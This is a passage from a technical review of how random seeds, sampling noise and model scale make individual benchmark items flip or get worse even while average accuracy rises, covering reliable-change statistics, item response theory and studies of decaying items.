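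Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Average test accuracy was 94.42%. The network classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. It classified both correctly in 21.83% of the runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two errors were independent. Jordan found that nearly all pairs of images behaved like this, as if the result for each image in each run were a separate toss of a biased coin.

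This gives the flip rate. If errors are independent, the variance of test accuracy equals the average of *m*(1 − *m*) divided by the number of images. Jordan's formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for the 10,000 test images, against 0.149 observed. The average of *m*(1 − *m*) is therefore 10,000 × 0.00145², or 0.021. Between two runs that differ only in their seed, about 2.1% of the images go from right to wrong and another 2.1% from wrong to right. Since the network misclassifies 5.58% of the images, more than a third of the second run's errors are on images the first run got right.

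Two training runs can disagree even when they share a seed. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with about 91.7% accuracy and found that two runs predicted different classes for about 8% of the images, including images that both runs got wrong in different ways. With the same starting weights and the same order of data, runs on ordinary processors were identical, but runs on graphics processors still disagreed on 3.7% of the images. Graphics processors can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and training magnifies tiny differences. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can cause as much disagreement as changing the seed.

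Language models show the same pattern of stable averages and unstable answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

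Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*. Average accuracy minus the share of items that two runs both got right gives the share that one run got right and the other got wrong. This was 85.05% − 82.44%, or 2.6%, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 10.5% on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A developer who retrained the WiC model with only the seed changed would therefore get about one item in ten wrong that the old model got right.

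In these examples, the seed mostly affects which items a model gets right, and the flips cancel out in the average. Sometimes, though, a seed makes the whole model worse. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, even with greedy decoding and the same questions. In the worst run, 41% of the responses lacked the final answer line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Jordan found similar instability when fine-tuning BERT-large, and larger real differences between seeds when the test images were unlike the training images. Wang notes that a training seed can affect many questions together, so formulas that assume independent errors may not hold for seed effects.

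Most reports on large models include too few runs to measure flips per item. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, to 2.2 on COPA, which has 100. These figures are for whole benchmarks, and as CIFAR-10 shows, many items can flip between runs even when accuracy varies little. Scores also depend on when training stops. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

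Whether seed noise counts as a real change depends on the question. If a company replaces one checkpoint with another, any fall in *p* between them is real for its users, whatever the cause. But someone who claims that larger models are worse at an item has to show that the fall is larger than retraining alone would produce.

### Regression to the mean

Chance can also create apparent regressions when people select items by their results. Suppose a developer runs every prompt eight times and lists those with eight correct answers as reliable. A prompt with *p* = 0.95 gets onto the list with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the developer then tests the listed prompts eight more times on the same model, each prompt with *p* = 0.95 again has a 66% chance of a perfect score, so about 34% of these prompts will seem to have regressed.

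This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again. It also happens with single answers. In the invented benchmark above, one in 14 of the items that were right on the first run is wrong on the second, and one in six of the wrong ones becomes right. Anyone who looked only at the items the first run got right would see the losses but none of the gains.

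Jordan's runs show the same effect for whole models. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average, so most of their advantage on the first half had been luck.

The remedy is to choose items with one batch of answers and measure them with a fresh batch. Testing the old model again alongside the new one shows how many of the chosen items would seem to regress even if the model had not changed.

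### The Reliable Change Index with ten samples per item

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from chance by asking models each question ten times. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B. The four models gave 80,000 answers in total, all at a temperature of 0.7.

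The study uses the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Three psychologists introduced the idea in 1984, according to *Reliable and clinically significant change*. A 1986 correction added a missing factor of the square root of two, according to *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025). The factor is needed because both the first and second scores contain error.

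In Cacioli's version, an item takes the place of the patient and its share of correct answers takes the place of the score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the reliability *r* of each model's item scores by splitting the ten answers into two halves at random, correlating the halves and adjusting for their shorter length.
2. Calculate each model's measurement error as the standard deviation of its item scores times √(1 − *r*).
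3. Combine the two models' errors by adding their squares and taking the square root.
4. Divide each item's change in score by this combined error, and call the change reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli uses "churn" for the share of items with a reliable change in either direction, although this share counts shifts in a score rather than single flips. The percentages of changed items below are out of all 2,000 items.

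| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Shift needed to count | 0.167 | 0.107 |

More than half of the items could not show a change because both models were always right or always wrong on them. Excluding these left 952 items for Llama and 652 for Qwen. Low-scoring items tended to improve and high-scoring ones to decline. Regression to the mean would predict this pattern, but an item near zero also has little room to fall.

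The data also give an estimate of pure sampling noise. For Llama 3, 78% of the variance in single answers came from stable differences between items. Multiplying the other 22% by *a*(1 − *a*) gives the average of *p*(1 − *p*), about 5%. This means that about 5% of the items would change from right to wrong between two single runs of the unchanged model. The same calculation gives about 1% for Qwen3. Both estimates are well below the figures from Wang's rule of thumb.

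They also show where the know-or-guess model fails. To score 37% on a ten-option test under that model, Llama 3 would have to guess on 70% of the items, or 1,400. Ten random guesses are all wrong 35% of the time, so about 490 items should have been wrong all ten times, but 906 were. Llama 3 often gave wrong answers consistently instead of guessing evenly.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with one greedy run of each model. Of the 425 items that the index counted as changed, the greedy runs missed 179, or 42%. An item can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the greedy answer stays right. Of the 329 items that flipped in the greedy runs, the index counted 83, or 25%, as unchanged. The abstract describes these 83 as 25% of unchanged items, and Xu and Wu repeat this, but they are only 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items. The 42% and 25% figures also assume that the index is right.

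### Problems with the count

The Llama figures are inconsistent. Churn of 21.3% on 2,000 items means 426 changed items, but the paper also reports that 33.7% of the 952 remaining items improved and 28.4% declined, which makes 591 changed items. The average shifts in the paper suggest that the smaller count left out items that shifted by exactly 0.2, though Cacioli does not explain the difference. With 591 items, Llama's churn would be 29.6%, slightly more than Qwen's 28.0%, so the finding that the minor Llama update changed less of the benchmark would no longer hold. The Qwen counts are consistent.

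A more serious problem is that the index uses the same error term for every item. That may be reasonable for a long questionnaire, but the noise in a share of correct answers depends on *p*. It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest when *p* is 0.5. At *p* = 0.5 with ten answers per model, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/10), or 0.22, so a change has to reach about 0.44 to fall outside the usual 95% range. The study's thresholds were 0.167 and 0.107. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so the smallest shift that exceeds either one is 0.2. An unchanged item with *p* = 0.5 shows a shift at least that large about half the time, and one with *p* = 0.9 about a quarter of the time.

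The study's single standard error, 0.058, is so low because it averages over many items with no measured noise. Llama 3 gave the same verdict all ten times on 1,430 of the 2,000 items, so all the noise came from the other 570. The typical standard error for those items was about 0.13, more than twice the study's value. Cacioli reports that using separate error terms for items of different difficulty flagged even more changes, and concludes that the single term is cautious. For items in the middle range, the arithmetic above suggests that it is not.

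Cacioli also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what chance alone would produce. The paper calls the shuffling "block-level", which suggests that all ten answers to an item moved together when the two versions' labels were swapped. If so, a swap turns an improvement into a decline of the same size, but a changed item still counts as changed. The test can then show whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether any change is real.

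The reported thresholds support this reading. If each of 426 changed items were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would be fewer than about 230 gains in 95% of trials. For 560 items, the limit would be about 299. Cacioli reports thresholds of 229 and 299. Gains and losses can't both exceed the threshold in such a test, because each threshold is more than half of the total. The paper reports that both did for Llama, with 321 gains and 270 losses, but those add up to 591, while the threshold is for 426 changed items. The counts that add up to 426 are 220 and 206, and neither exceeds the threshold.

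Even allowing for these objections, chance can't explain most of the large shifts. About 301 of the 426 Llama items (70.7%) and 472 of the 560 Qwen items (84.3%) shifted by 0.4 or more. Even if every item that was not always right or always wrong had an unchanged *p* of 0.5, chance would produce shifts this large in only about 12% of them, or 110 Llama items and 75 Qwen items. That leaves at least 190 large shifts for Llama and nearly 400 for Qwen, or about 10% and 20% of the benchmark.

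Some items must also have truly got worse. If all of those shifts had been gains and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen. It rose by only 1.6 and 2.8, so real losses must have offset some of the gains. The results by subject also suggest real losses. Luck in sampling would produce about as many gains as losses in every subject, but Llama 3.1 had only 0.66 gains for every loss in physics and Qwen3 had 0.80 in law, while each improved in the other three subjects.

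Cacioli recommends at least three answers per item because three already give a reliability of 0.90. High reliability means the scores separate easy items from hard ones, not that they can detect a change in one item. Even if the old model gets all three answers right and the new one gets all three wrong, a standard exact test gives a 10% chance of a split this extreme if nothing had changed. Detecting a shift of 0.2 in an item near *p* = 0.5 takes about 50 answers from each model.

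### Fifty samples per item

Xu and Wu tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 items and collected 50 answers per item from each model. The items came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

They counted an item as changed only if its share of correct answers shifted by at least 0.2 and the shift passed Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how often a split this uneven would arise if both models had the same success probability. Because they ran it on hundreds of items, they tightened it to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.

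Their permutation test avoids the problem in Cacioli's. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50 and repeated the whole classification. Mixing individual answers removes any real difference between the models, so any remaining changes are due to chance. No item counted as changed in at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles, whereas between 12% and 24% of items did with the real labels.

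| Upgrade | Benchmark | Accuracy (points) | Items better | Items worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

This is much stronger evidence than single flips that models get worse on some items while their average improves. The percentages are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that models answered correctly only some of the time. They rejected MMLU-Pro, among others, for having too few such items. They also tested the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in the service during that time could look like a difference between versions.

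A real fall in success probability doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge or skill. The 3.9-point drop on IFBench almost disappeared when Xu and Wu used the benchmark's looser scoring, which allows small differences in format. They also tested only one checkpoint of each version, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost the same items if OpenAI had retrained it with a different seed.

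## The assumption that a better model is better on every item

Xu and Wu's results contradict an assumption built into much of testing, that the probability of answering any given item correctly never falls as overall ability rises. The probability may rise faster for some items than for others, and for some it may not rise at all. A single negative flip doesn't violate the assumption, since it may be due to chance.

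### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to measure people's ability from their answers to test questions. It gives each responder, whether a person or a model, a single number for ability. Each item gets a curve that relates ability to *P*, the probability of a correct answer. A widely used version is the two-parameter logistic model:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

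Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, and a responder whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The slope *a*, also called discrimination, sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. The function exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

For example, an item X might have difficulty 1 and slope 1.5. For a responder with ability 0, the exponent is −1.5 × (0 − 1) = 1.5, and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so *P* = 1/5.48, or 0.18. The table adds two more abilities and a second item, Y, with difficulty 0.5 and slope 0.5.

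| Ability | *P* for item X | *P* for item Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Both curves rise because their slopes are positive. As ability increases, *P* changes at a rate of *a* × *P* × (1 − *P*), which always has the same sign as *a*, so a negative slope would make the curve fall along its whole length. No value of *a* produces a curve that falls and then recovers, so fitting this model to an item with a dip gives a smooth curve that doesn't show the dip.

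### Forecasts that depend on the curve

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) use these curves to predict how language models improve with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. They found that a model's ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Putting that line into the formula gives a forecast for every question, and if the slopes are positive, no forecast falls as compute grows.

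The data cover 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and 37,682 multiple-choice questions, or about 249 million pairs of checkpoint and question. The two-parameter model describes all the results with about 141,000 numbers: an ability for each checkpoint on each of the ten benchmarks, and a difficulty and slope for each question. After calibration on earlier models, 50 questions per benchmark are enough to estimate a new model's ability.

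Truong and colleagues judged the method by whether forecasts from smaller models could identify which of two sets of training data would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model. The best version used the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of just whether it answered correctly. It matched the best conventional forecast on three benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. On the other three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), it found no useful trend.

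They attribute these failures to questions that are too alike, so that each one does little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions where the method worked well. Non-monotone questions could also make the curves fit badly, but the comparison of training data can't detect them. It uses averages over each benchmark, so a forecast that is too high on one question can cancel one that is too low on another.

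### Accuracy profiles

Checking the assumption directly requires an accuracy curve for each item that can fall as overall accuracy rises. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) trained the same image network many times and tested it repeatedly during training. For each image, they plotted the share of runs that classified it correctly against the network's aggregate accuracy at that stage. They call this curve the image's accuracy profile.

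They define two properties that a method of learning might have:

- **Accuracy monotonicity:** more resources, such as data, training time or model size, never lower the success probability on any item.
- **Universal difficulty:** if one learning algorithm finds item X at least as hard as item Y, every other algorithm does too.

Neither property implies the other. In the table above, both items are monotone, but X is harder than Y for a weak responder and easier for a strong one.

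One simple model of learning has both of these properties. It assigns each network a skill and each item a difficulty, and the success probability depends only on the gap between them. This is almost the logistic model with all slopes equal. Another model treats learning as dividing the space of inputs into ever smaller cubes and approximating the right answer within each. Kaplun and colleagues show that in this model, the error on every item stays below a bound that falls as resources grow. This is weaker than monotonicity, since the error can rise for a while and still stay below the bound.

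In real networks, Kaplun and colleagues found that a significant fraction of images in standard datasets had non-monotone profiles, with similar results for different network designs. They scored each profile by adding up all its drops and counted any image scoring above 0.1 as non-monotone. For example, an image whose success probability rises to 0.7, falls to 0.5 and then climbs to 0.9 scores 0.2.

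One example is a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a football. Only the more accurate networks recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to predict "Dalmatian". Certainty can also fall as networks improve. Weak networks classify a picture of corn cobs as a honeycomb, while somewhat better ones give honeycomb a low probability but do not yet give corn a high one.

The scores probably overstate how common non-monotone images are, because chance drops add to the score and chance rises do not cancel them. The ImageNet profiles came from ten seeds per network design, so an image's estimated success probability can move by 0.1 when one run changes its answer. The CIFAR-10 profiles came from 50 runs and were smoothed, which reduces the problem.

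A separate experiment gives better evidence that some of the drops are real. Kaplun and colleagues took images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. To avoid wrong labels, they kept only images that a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, classified correctly. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and picked the 100 images in each class with the largest drops, 1,000 in all. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points.

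Images picked for their drops should look less extreme on a fresh test, because of regression to the mean. But DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select them, also got worse on them as its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose, so luck in the original runs can't explain the whole effect. The experiment doesn't show how common such images are, because it was designed to find the worst cases.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch had many non-monotone images, but networks of the same design that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had almost none, even at equal aggregate accuracy. The pretrained networks also improved on the 1,000 selected images as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. For CLIP, this is partly a result of the selection, because CLIP helped choose the images, but the ImageNet-pretrained networks were not used to choose them.

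The two groups also differed in training. The networks that started from scratch were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 30 epochs, and the pretrained ones on 5,000 images for three epochs with a tenth of the initial learning rate. The shorter training and lower learning rate may explain some of the difference in results.

### What an ideal learner would do

A result about Bayesian inference gives the best theoretical reason to expect monotone items. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The argument in Kaplun and colleagues runs as follows:

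1. The learner's prior is correct: it matches the process that generates the data and the labels.
2. The learner updates its probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require.
3. It predicts the label with the highest probability.
4. Given 1 and 2, its probabilities are accurate. When its top label has a probability of 70%, that label is right 70% of the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore the average probability of its top label.
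5. Its current probabilities equal the average of those it might hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely each outcome is.
6. The highest value in an average of several sets of probabilities cannot exceed the average of their highest values. Another observation therefore cannot lower expected accuracy.

Suppose the learner gives a picture a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog. The next observation is equally likely to raise the probability of "cat" to 90% or lower it to 30%, so the average is still 60%. But the top label has a probability of 90% in the first case ("cat") and 70% in the second ("dog"), so expected accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

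This average covers both possible labels, but a test item has one fixed label. If the picture is a cat, the learner starts out right, but the observation will mislead it with probability 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 25%, so its success probability on this item falls from 100% to 75%. If the picture is a dog, it rises from 0 to 87.5%. Over many such pictures, 15% of the answers would go from right to wrong and 35% from wrong to right, which accounts for the 20-point gain.

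Even an ideal learner with a correct prior can therefore have non-monotone items. The definition of accuracy monotonicity applies to items with fixed labels, so the proof establishes less than the definition requires.

Real training also breaks the premises. Kaplun and colleagues suggest that the first one fails, and that non-monotone items may come from "mismatched priors". A network's design, starting weights and training method act as an implicit prior by making some solutions more likely than others, and this prior may not match the world. Pretraining may bring it closer, which would fit the finding that so few images were non-monotone for pretrained networks.

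The second premise fails too, because ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps that are not exact Bayesian updates. The proof is also about new observations, while the experiments varied training time, which mostly means more passes over the same images. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters most.

### When more data raises the average error

Theorists have also studied whether more training data always lowers the average error. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, define the expected learning curve as the error averaged over all inputs and over many random training sets of each size, so one unlucky training set can't make the curve rise. For some ordinary methods the curve doesn't fall steadily, though many researchers expect it to.

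In some cases, which Loog and Viering call dipping, the error is lowest at some limited amount of data, then rises as more is added and never falls back to that minimum. Dipping requires that the best possible solution lie outside the set of models the learner can produce, and that the learner minimise something other than the error rate used to judge it. The second condition is normal in machine learning, because the error rate is hard to minimise directly.

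Such curves also occur on real problems. An earlier analysis of a large database concluded that most learning curves on real classification tasks are well behaved. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a new version of the database that measures the curves at more training set sizes, calls that conclusion premature and finds more misbehaviour. Rescaling the input features can fix some of it.

Pestov (2022), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, gives an example that is simple enough to calculate. Imagine inputs spread evenly over two halves of a space. In the left half, 10% have a rare label and the rest have a common one. In the right half, all have the common label. The learner predicts whichever label is in the majority among its training examples. At first it treats the whole space as one region, and later it splits the space and takes a separate vote in each half.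 With a few training examples, the error rates are:

| | 3 examples, no split | 3 in each half | 5 in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 10.58% | 12.24% | 10.68% |
| Right half | 0.73% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | 5.65% | 6.12% | 5.34% |

Going from three examples to six raises the average error. The split concentrates the rare labels in the left half, where two rare labels among three examples form a majority.

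In 1996, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no learning rule could approach the lowest possible error on every problem as data accumulate and also never get worse along the way. As *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) points out, a learner that always returns the same model trivially meets the second requirement, but its error can be large. Pestov disproved the conjecture with a rule that splits a region only when the labels there are sufficiently mixed.

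Some standard methods also have average error that never rises with more data, as long as their assumptions hold. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) asked whether this is true of maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) shows that it is in several cases, with proofs found by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Error here means the extra penalty for predicting new data with the fitted distribution instead of the true one. When the data follow a normal distribution, each additional observation lowers the expected error, and by less each time. The guarantee can fail when the data do not follow the assumed distribution.

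None of these guarantees covers individual items. If every item is monotone, the average must be too, but the average can be monotone even when some items are not. For example, the average error in the table falls from 5.65% in the first column to 5.34% in the last, while the left half gets slightly worse. For an input there with the common label, the success probability drops from 99.3% to 99.1%. A rule like Pestov's ensures that such losses never outweigh the gains elsewhere, but it does not have to prevent them.

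### Is a non-monotone item defective?

Test designers often treat a non-monotone item as faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four faults that can cause the pattern: a wrong answer key, bad grading, an ambiguous question, and a question that tests something other than the intended skill. If the key is wrong, for example, stronger models will more often give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

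Their method looks for items that do not fit with the rest of a test:

1. For each pair of items, find the function that best predicts the score on one from the score on the other, among functions that never decrease.
2. Calculate how much of the variation this function explains, with a sign for the direction of the relationship.
3. Average the results over all the pairs an item belongs to, and send the items with the lowest averages to human reviewers first.

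Hardy and colleagues tested this on three AI benchmarks with lists of known bad items. The AUC for ranking bad items above good ones was between 0.861 and 0.908. Ordinary correlation between items did almost as well, at 0.865 to 0.889. Some of the lists may favour statistical methods, because statistical flagging had helped to identify the bad items.

The method does not test for dips directly. If answers are only right or wrong, the score on one item takes just two values, so a function of that score can't fall and then recover. A low average may mean that an item has a dip or that the answers are mostly noise. Hardy and colleagues say that their score does not identify the cause, and that it may flag too many items on tests that measure several skills or are non-monotone by design.

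The opposite view is that a sound question can have a dip because of how people or models arrive at their answers. In *Microstate Response Model*, Lee and Jo (2026) found dips in human answers to PISA 2015, an international test of 15-year-olds. For each item, they ranked students by their scores on the other items in the subject, and they examined three items closely.

The correct answer to one science question about a weather balloon was that its material could not stretch any further, but 79% of the students who got it wrong chose the option that the pressure inside increases. This wrong answer was most popular among students ranked slightly above the middle, 68% of whom chose it. The correct answer was least popular in the third-lowest tenth of students, where 16% chose it, and was more popular among students ranked either lower or higher.

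To get one reading question right, students had to make three correct yes-or-no judgements. The success rate on the first two rose steadily with ability. On the third, it fell from 33% in the lowest decile of students to 17% in the fifth decile, then rose to 38% in the highest. More than half of all students got only the third judgement wrong. Students in the middle had learned enough to be drawn to a particular wrong answer, while many of the weakest were presumably guessing.

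Lee and Jo model this by assuming that each answer can be reached by several hidden routes. Each route has a weight that depends on ability, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In this invented example, with each step in ability, the weight of guessing stays the same, the weight of a misconception grows tenfold, and the weight of real knowledge grows fiftyfold.

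| Ability | Lucky guess | Wrong guess | Misconception | Knowledge | *P* (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 71% |

As models improve, their answers come mostly from guessing, then from the misconception, and finally from knowledge. In this account, the probability of a right answer can fall and then rise again only if there are at least two routes to it, such as luck and knowledge.

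The drops on the reading and science items were each more than six times their standard error. Lee and Jo chose the items, and the groups of students to compare, after seeing the fitted curves, which exaggerates such figures. But chance is very unlikely to produce drops that large, even among 241 items. The drop on the third item, in mathematics, is less certain, at about four standard errors.

A dip in a fitted curve is weak evidence without such checks. Lee and Jo simulated tests with 13 items that had dips and 115 that did not. Their model flagged 69% of the items with dips but also 21.5% of those without, so only about a quarter of the flagged items had a real dip. The two-parameter logistic model missed all 13 dips.

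If the chance of answering an item correctly can dip as ability rises, some other condition must ensure that a higher ability score means better performance. Lee and Jo apply the requirement to the whole test instead of to each item. Higher ability must never lower the chance of getting every item right or raise the chance of getting every item wrong. Without this condition, the fitted ability scale in their simulations placed stronger responders below weaker ones in 513 of 810 datasets. This never happened when they imposed the condition.

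The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lee and Jo accept that a test designer may want to remove items with dips, and they do not call such items healthy. The balloon question has a correct key, but a right answer to it is poor evidence that a student is better than average. Someone who wants to rank models therefore has good reason to drop such an item, but it needs to stay if the aim is to find out whether a new model will fail where the old one succeeded. Removing items because they are non-monotone also makes models look more monotone than they are, so the cleaned benchmark can't be evidence for the assumption.

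## Test items on which larger models do worse

A decaying item is one on which a larger model's true probability of success is lower than that of a smaller model from the same family. Researchers look for such items to test whether the larger model is at least as good on every item. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) made the first careful count of decaying items in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* In earlier work, larger pretrained models did better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but larger networks without pretraining did worse on rare subgroups.

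Zhong and colleagues used five sizes of BERT. For each size, they pretrained ten models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 50 models per size and task. The main task was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two were QQP, in which it decides whether two questions have the same meaning, and SST-2, in which it decides whether a text is positive or negative. Pretraining alone took about 3,840 hours on an eight-core TPU, a Google chip for machine learning.

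The table shows the results on MNLI. The last two columns give the share of items on which two models of the same size disagree.

| Size | Layers | Accuracy | Same pretraining, new fine-tuning seed | New pretraining seed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 4 | 74.3% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| SMALL | 4 | 76.7% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| MEDIUM | 8 | 78.9% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| BASE | 12 | 81.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| LARGE | 24 | 83.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

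### Why one model of each size is not enough

The obvious way to find items on which larger models do worse is to fine-tune one BASE and one LARGE model and list the items that only BASE gets right. On MNLI, LARGE was worse on 4.5% of the items and better on 7%, a net accuracy gain of 2.5 points.

But two BASE models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree on about 8% of the items, although their accuracies differ by just 0.1 points. The variances in the paper imply that in nearly all of these disagreements, one model is right and the other is wrong. Each model is right in about half of them, so roughly 4% of the items go from right to wrong when only the fine-tuning seed changes. The figure is just over 5% when the pretraining seed changes too. Replacing BASE with LARGE therefore broke no more items than retraining BASE with new pretraining and fine-tuning seeds would have, so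 the 4.5% is not evidence that size made any item worse.

Most of this noise comes from fine-tuning. Across the tasks and sizes, fine-tuning seeds caused two to eight times as much variance in individual answers as pretraining seeds did. This variance also grew with model size, even among items with similar average accuracy, so a larger model's answers are no less likely to change by chance when it is fine-tuned again.

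### A baseline made by mixing the sizes

With many models of each size, one can estimate an item's success probability at each size as the share of models that get it right. Subtracting MINI's share from LARGE's gives the item's change. The items with large negative changes include both decaying items and items on which the LARGE models scored low by chance.

To estimate how many items larger models would appear to do worse on by chance, Zhong and colleagues put five MINI and five LARGE models into group A and the other five of each into group B. Both groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is due to chance. For a given threshold, such as 0.4, the baseline is the share of items on which group A does worse than group B by at least that much.

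Their theorem states that, on average over the random seeds, the left tail minus the baseline cannot exceed the true share of decaying items. The proof considers one item at a time:

1. A decaying item adds one to the true count. It can add at most one to the left tail, so it cannot make the estimate too high.
2. An item that does not decay adds nothing to the true count. The estimate is safe if this item is at least as likely to show a drop in the mixed comparison as in the real one.
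3. In the real comparison, a false drop requires LARGE models to fail and MINI models to succeed. Mixing swaps half of the models. The group that has to fail now includes MINI models, which fail at least as easily, and the group that has to succeed includes LARGE models, which succeed at least as easily. A drop is therefore at least as likely after mixing.
4. Adding up all the items gives the theorem.

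Suppose that MINI has a 50% chance of getting an item right, LARGE has a 90% chance, and there are two models of each size. The item appears to collapse completely if both MINI models are right and both LARGE models are wrong, which has a probability of 0.5² × 0.1², or 0.25%. In the mixed comparison, one MINI and one LARGE model have to be wrong and the other two right, which has a probability of (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.9), or 2.25%. The baseline overstates this item's false alarms ninefold, so the bound is conservative. The baseline would be exact if the two sizes had equal success probabilities.

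The proof requires all the models to be independent, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are not. Suppose one in ten MINI pretraining runs leads to models that always get an item right, and the rest lead to models that always get it wrong. LARGE models get it right in 20% of fine-tuning runs, whatever the pretraining seed, so LARGE is better on average (20% against 10%). But with two pretrained models of each size and many fine-tuning runs, there is a 1% chance that both MINI models lead to correct answers every time, and accuracy then appears to drop by 0.8 from MINI to LARGE. Groups that mix the two sizes can't differ by more than 0.5 here, so the baseline would miss this false drop.

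Zhong and colleagues therefore combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into one ensemble, leaving ten independent predictors per size. Strictly speaking, the bound then applies to these ensembles, in which much of the fine-tuning noise has averaged out. The results for MINI and LARGE on MNLI were:

| Drop of at least | Left tail | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
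| 0.9 | 0.91% | below 0.0001% | 0.91% |
| 1.0 | 0.48% | below 0.0001% | 0.48% |

Each difference is a lower bound, so the largest one is the most informative. At least about 4% of MNLI items decay between MINI and LARGE, while accuracy rises by almost 10 points. Treating all 50 models as independent would have given a lower bound of 6%.

### How the bound depends on size and seeds

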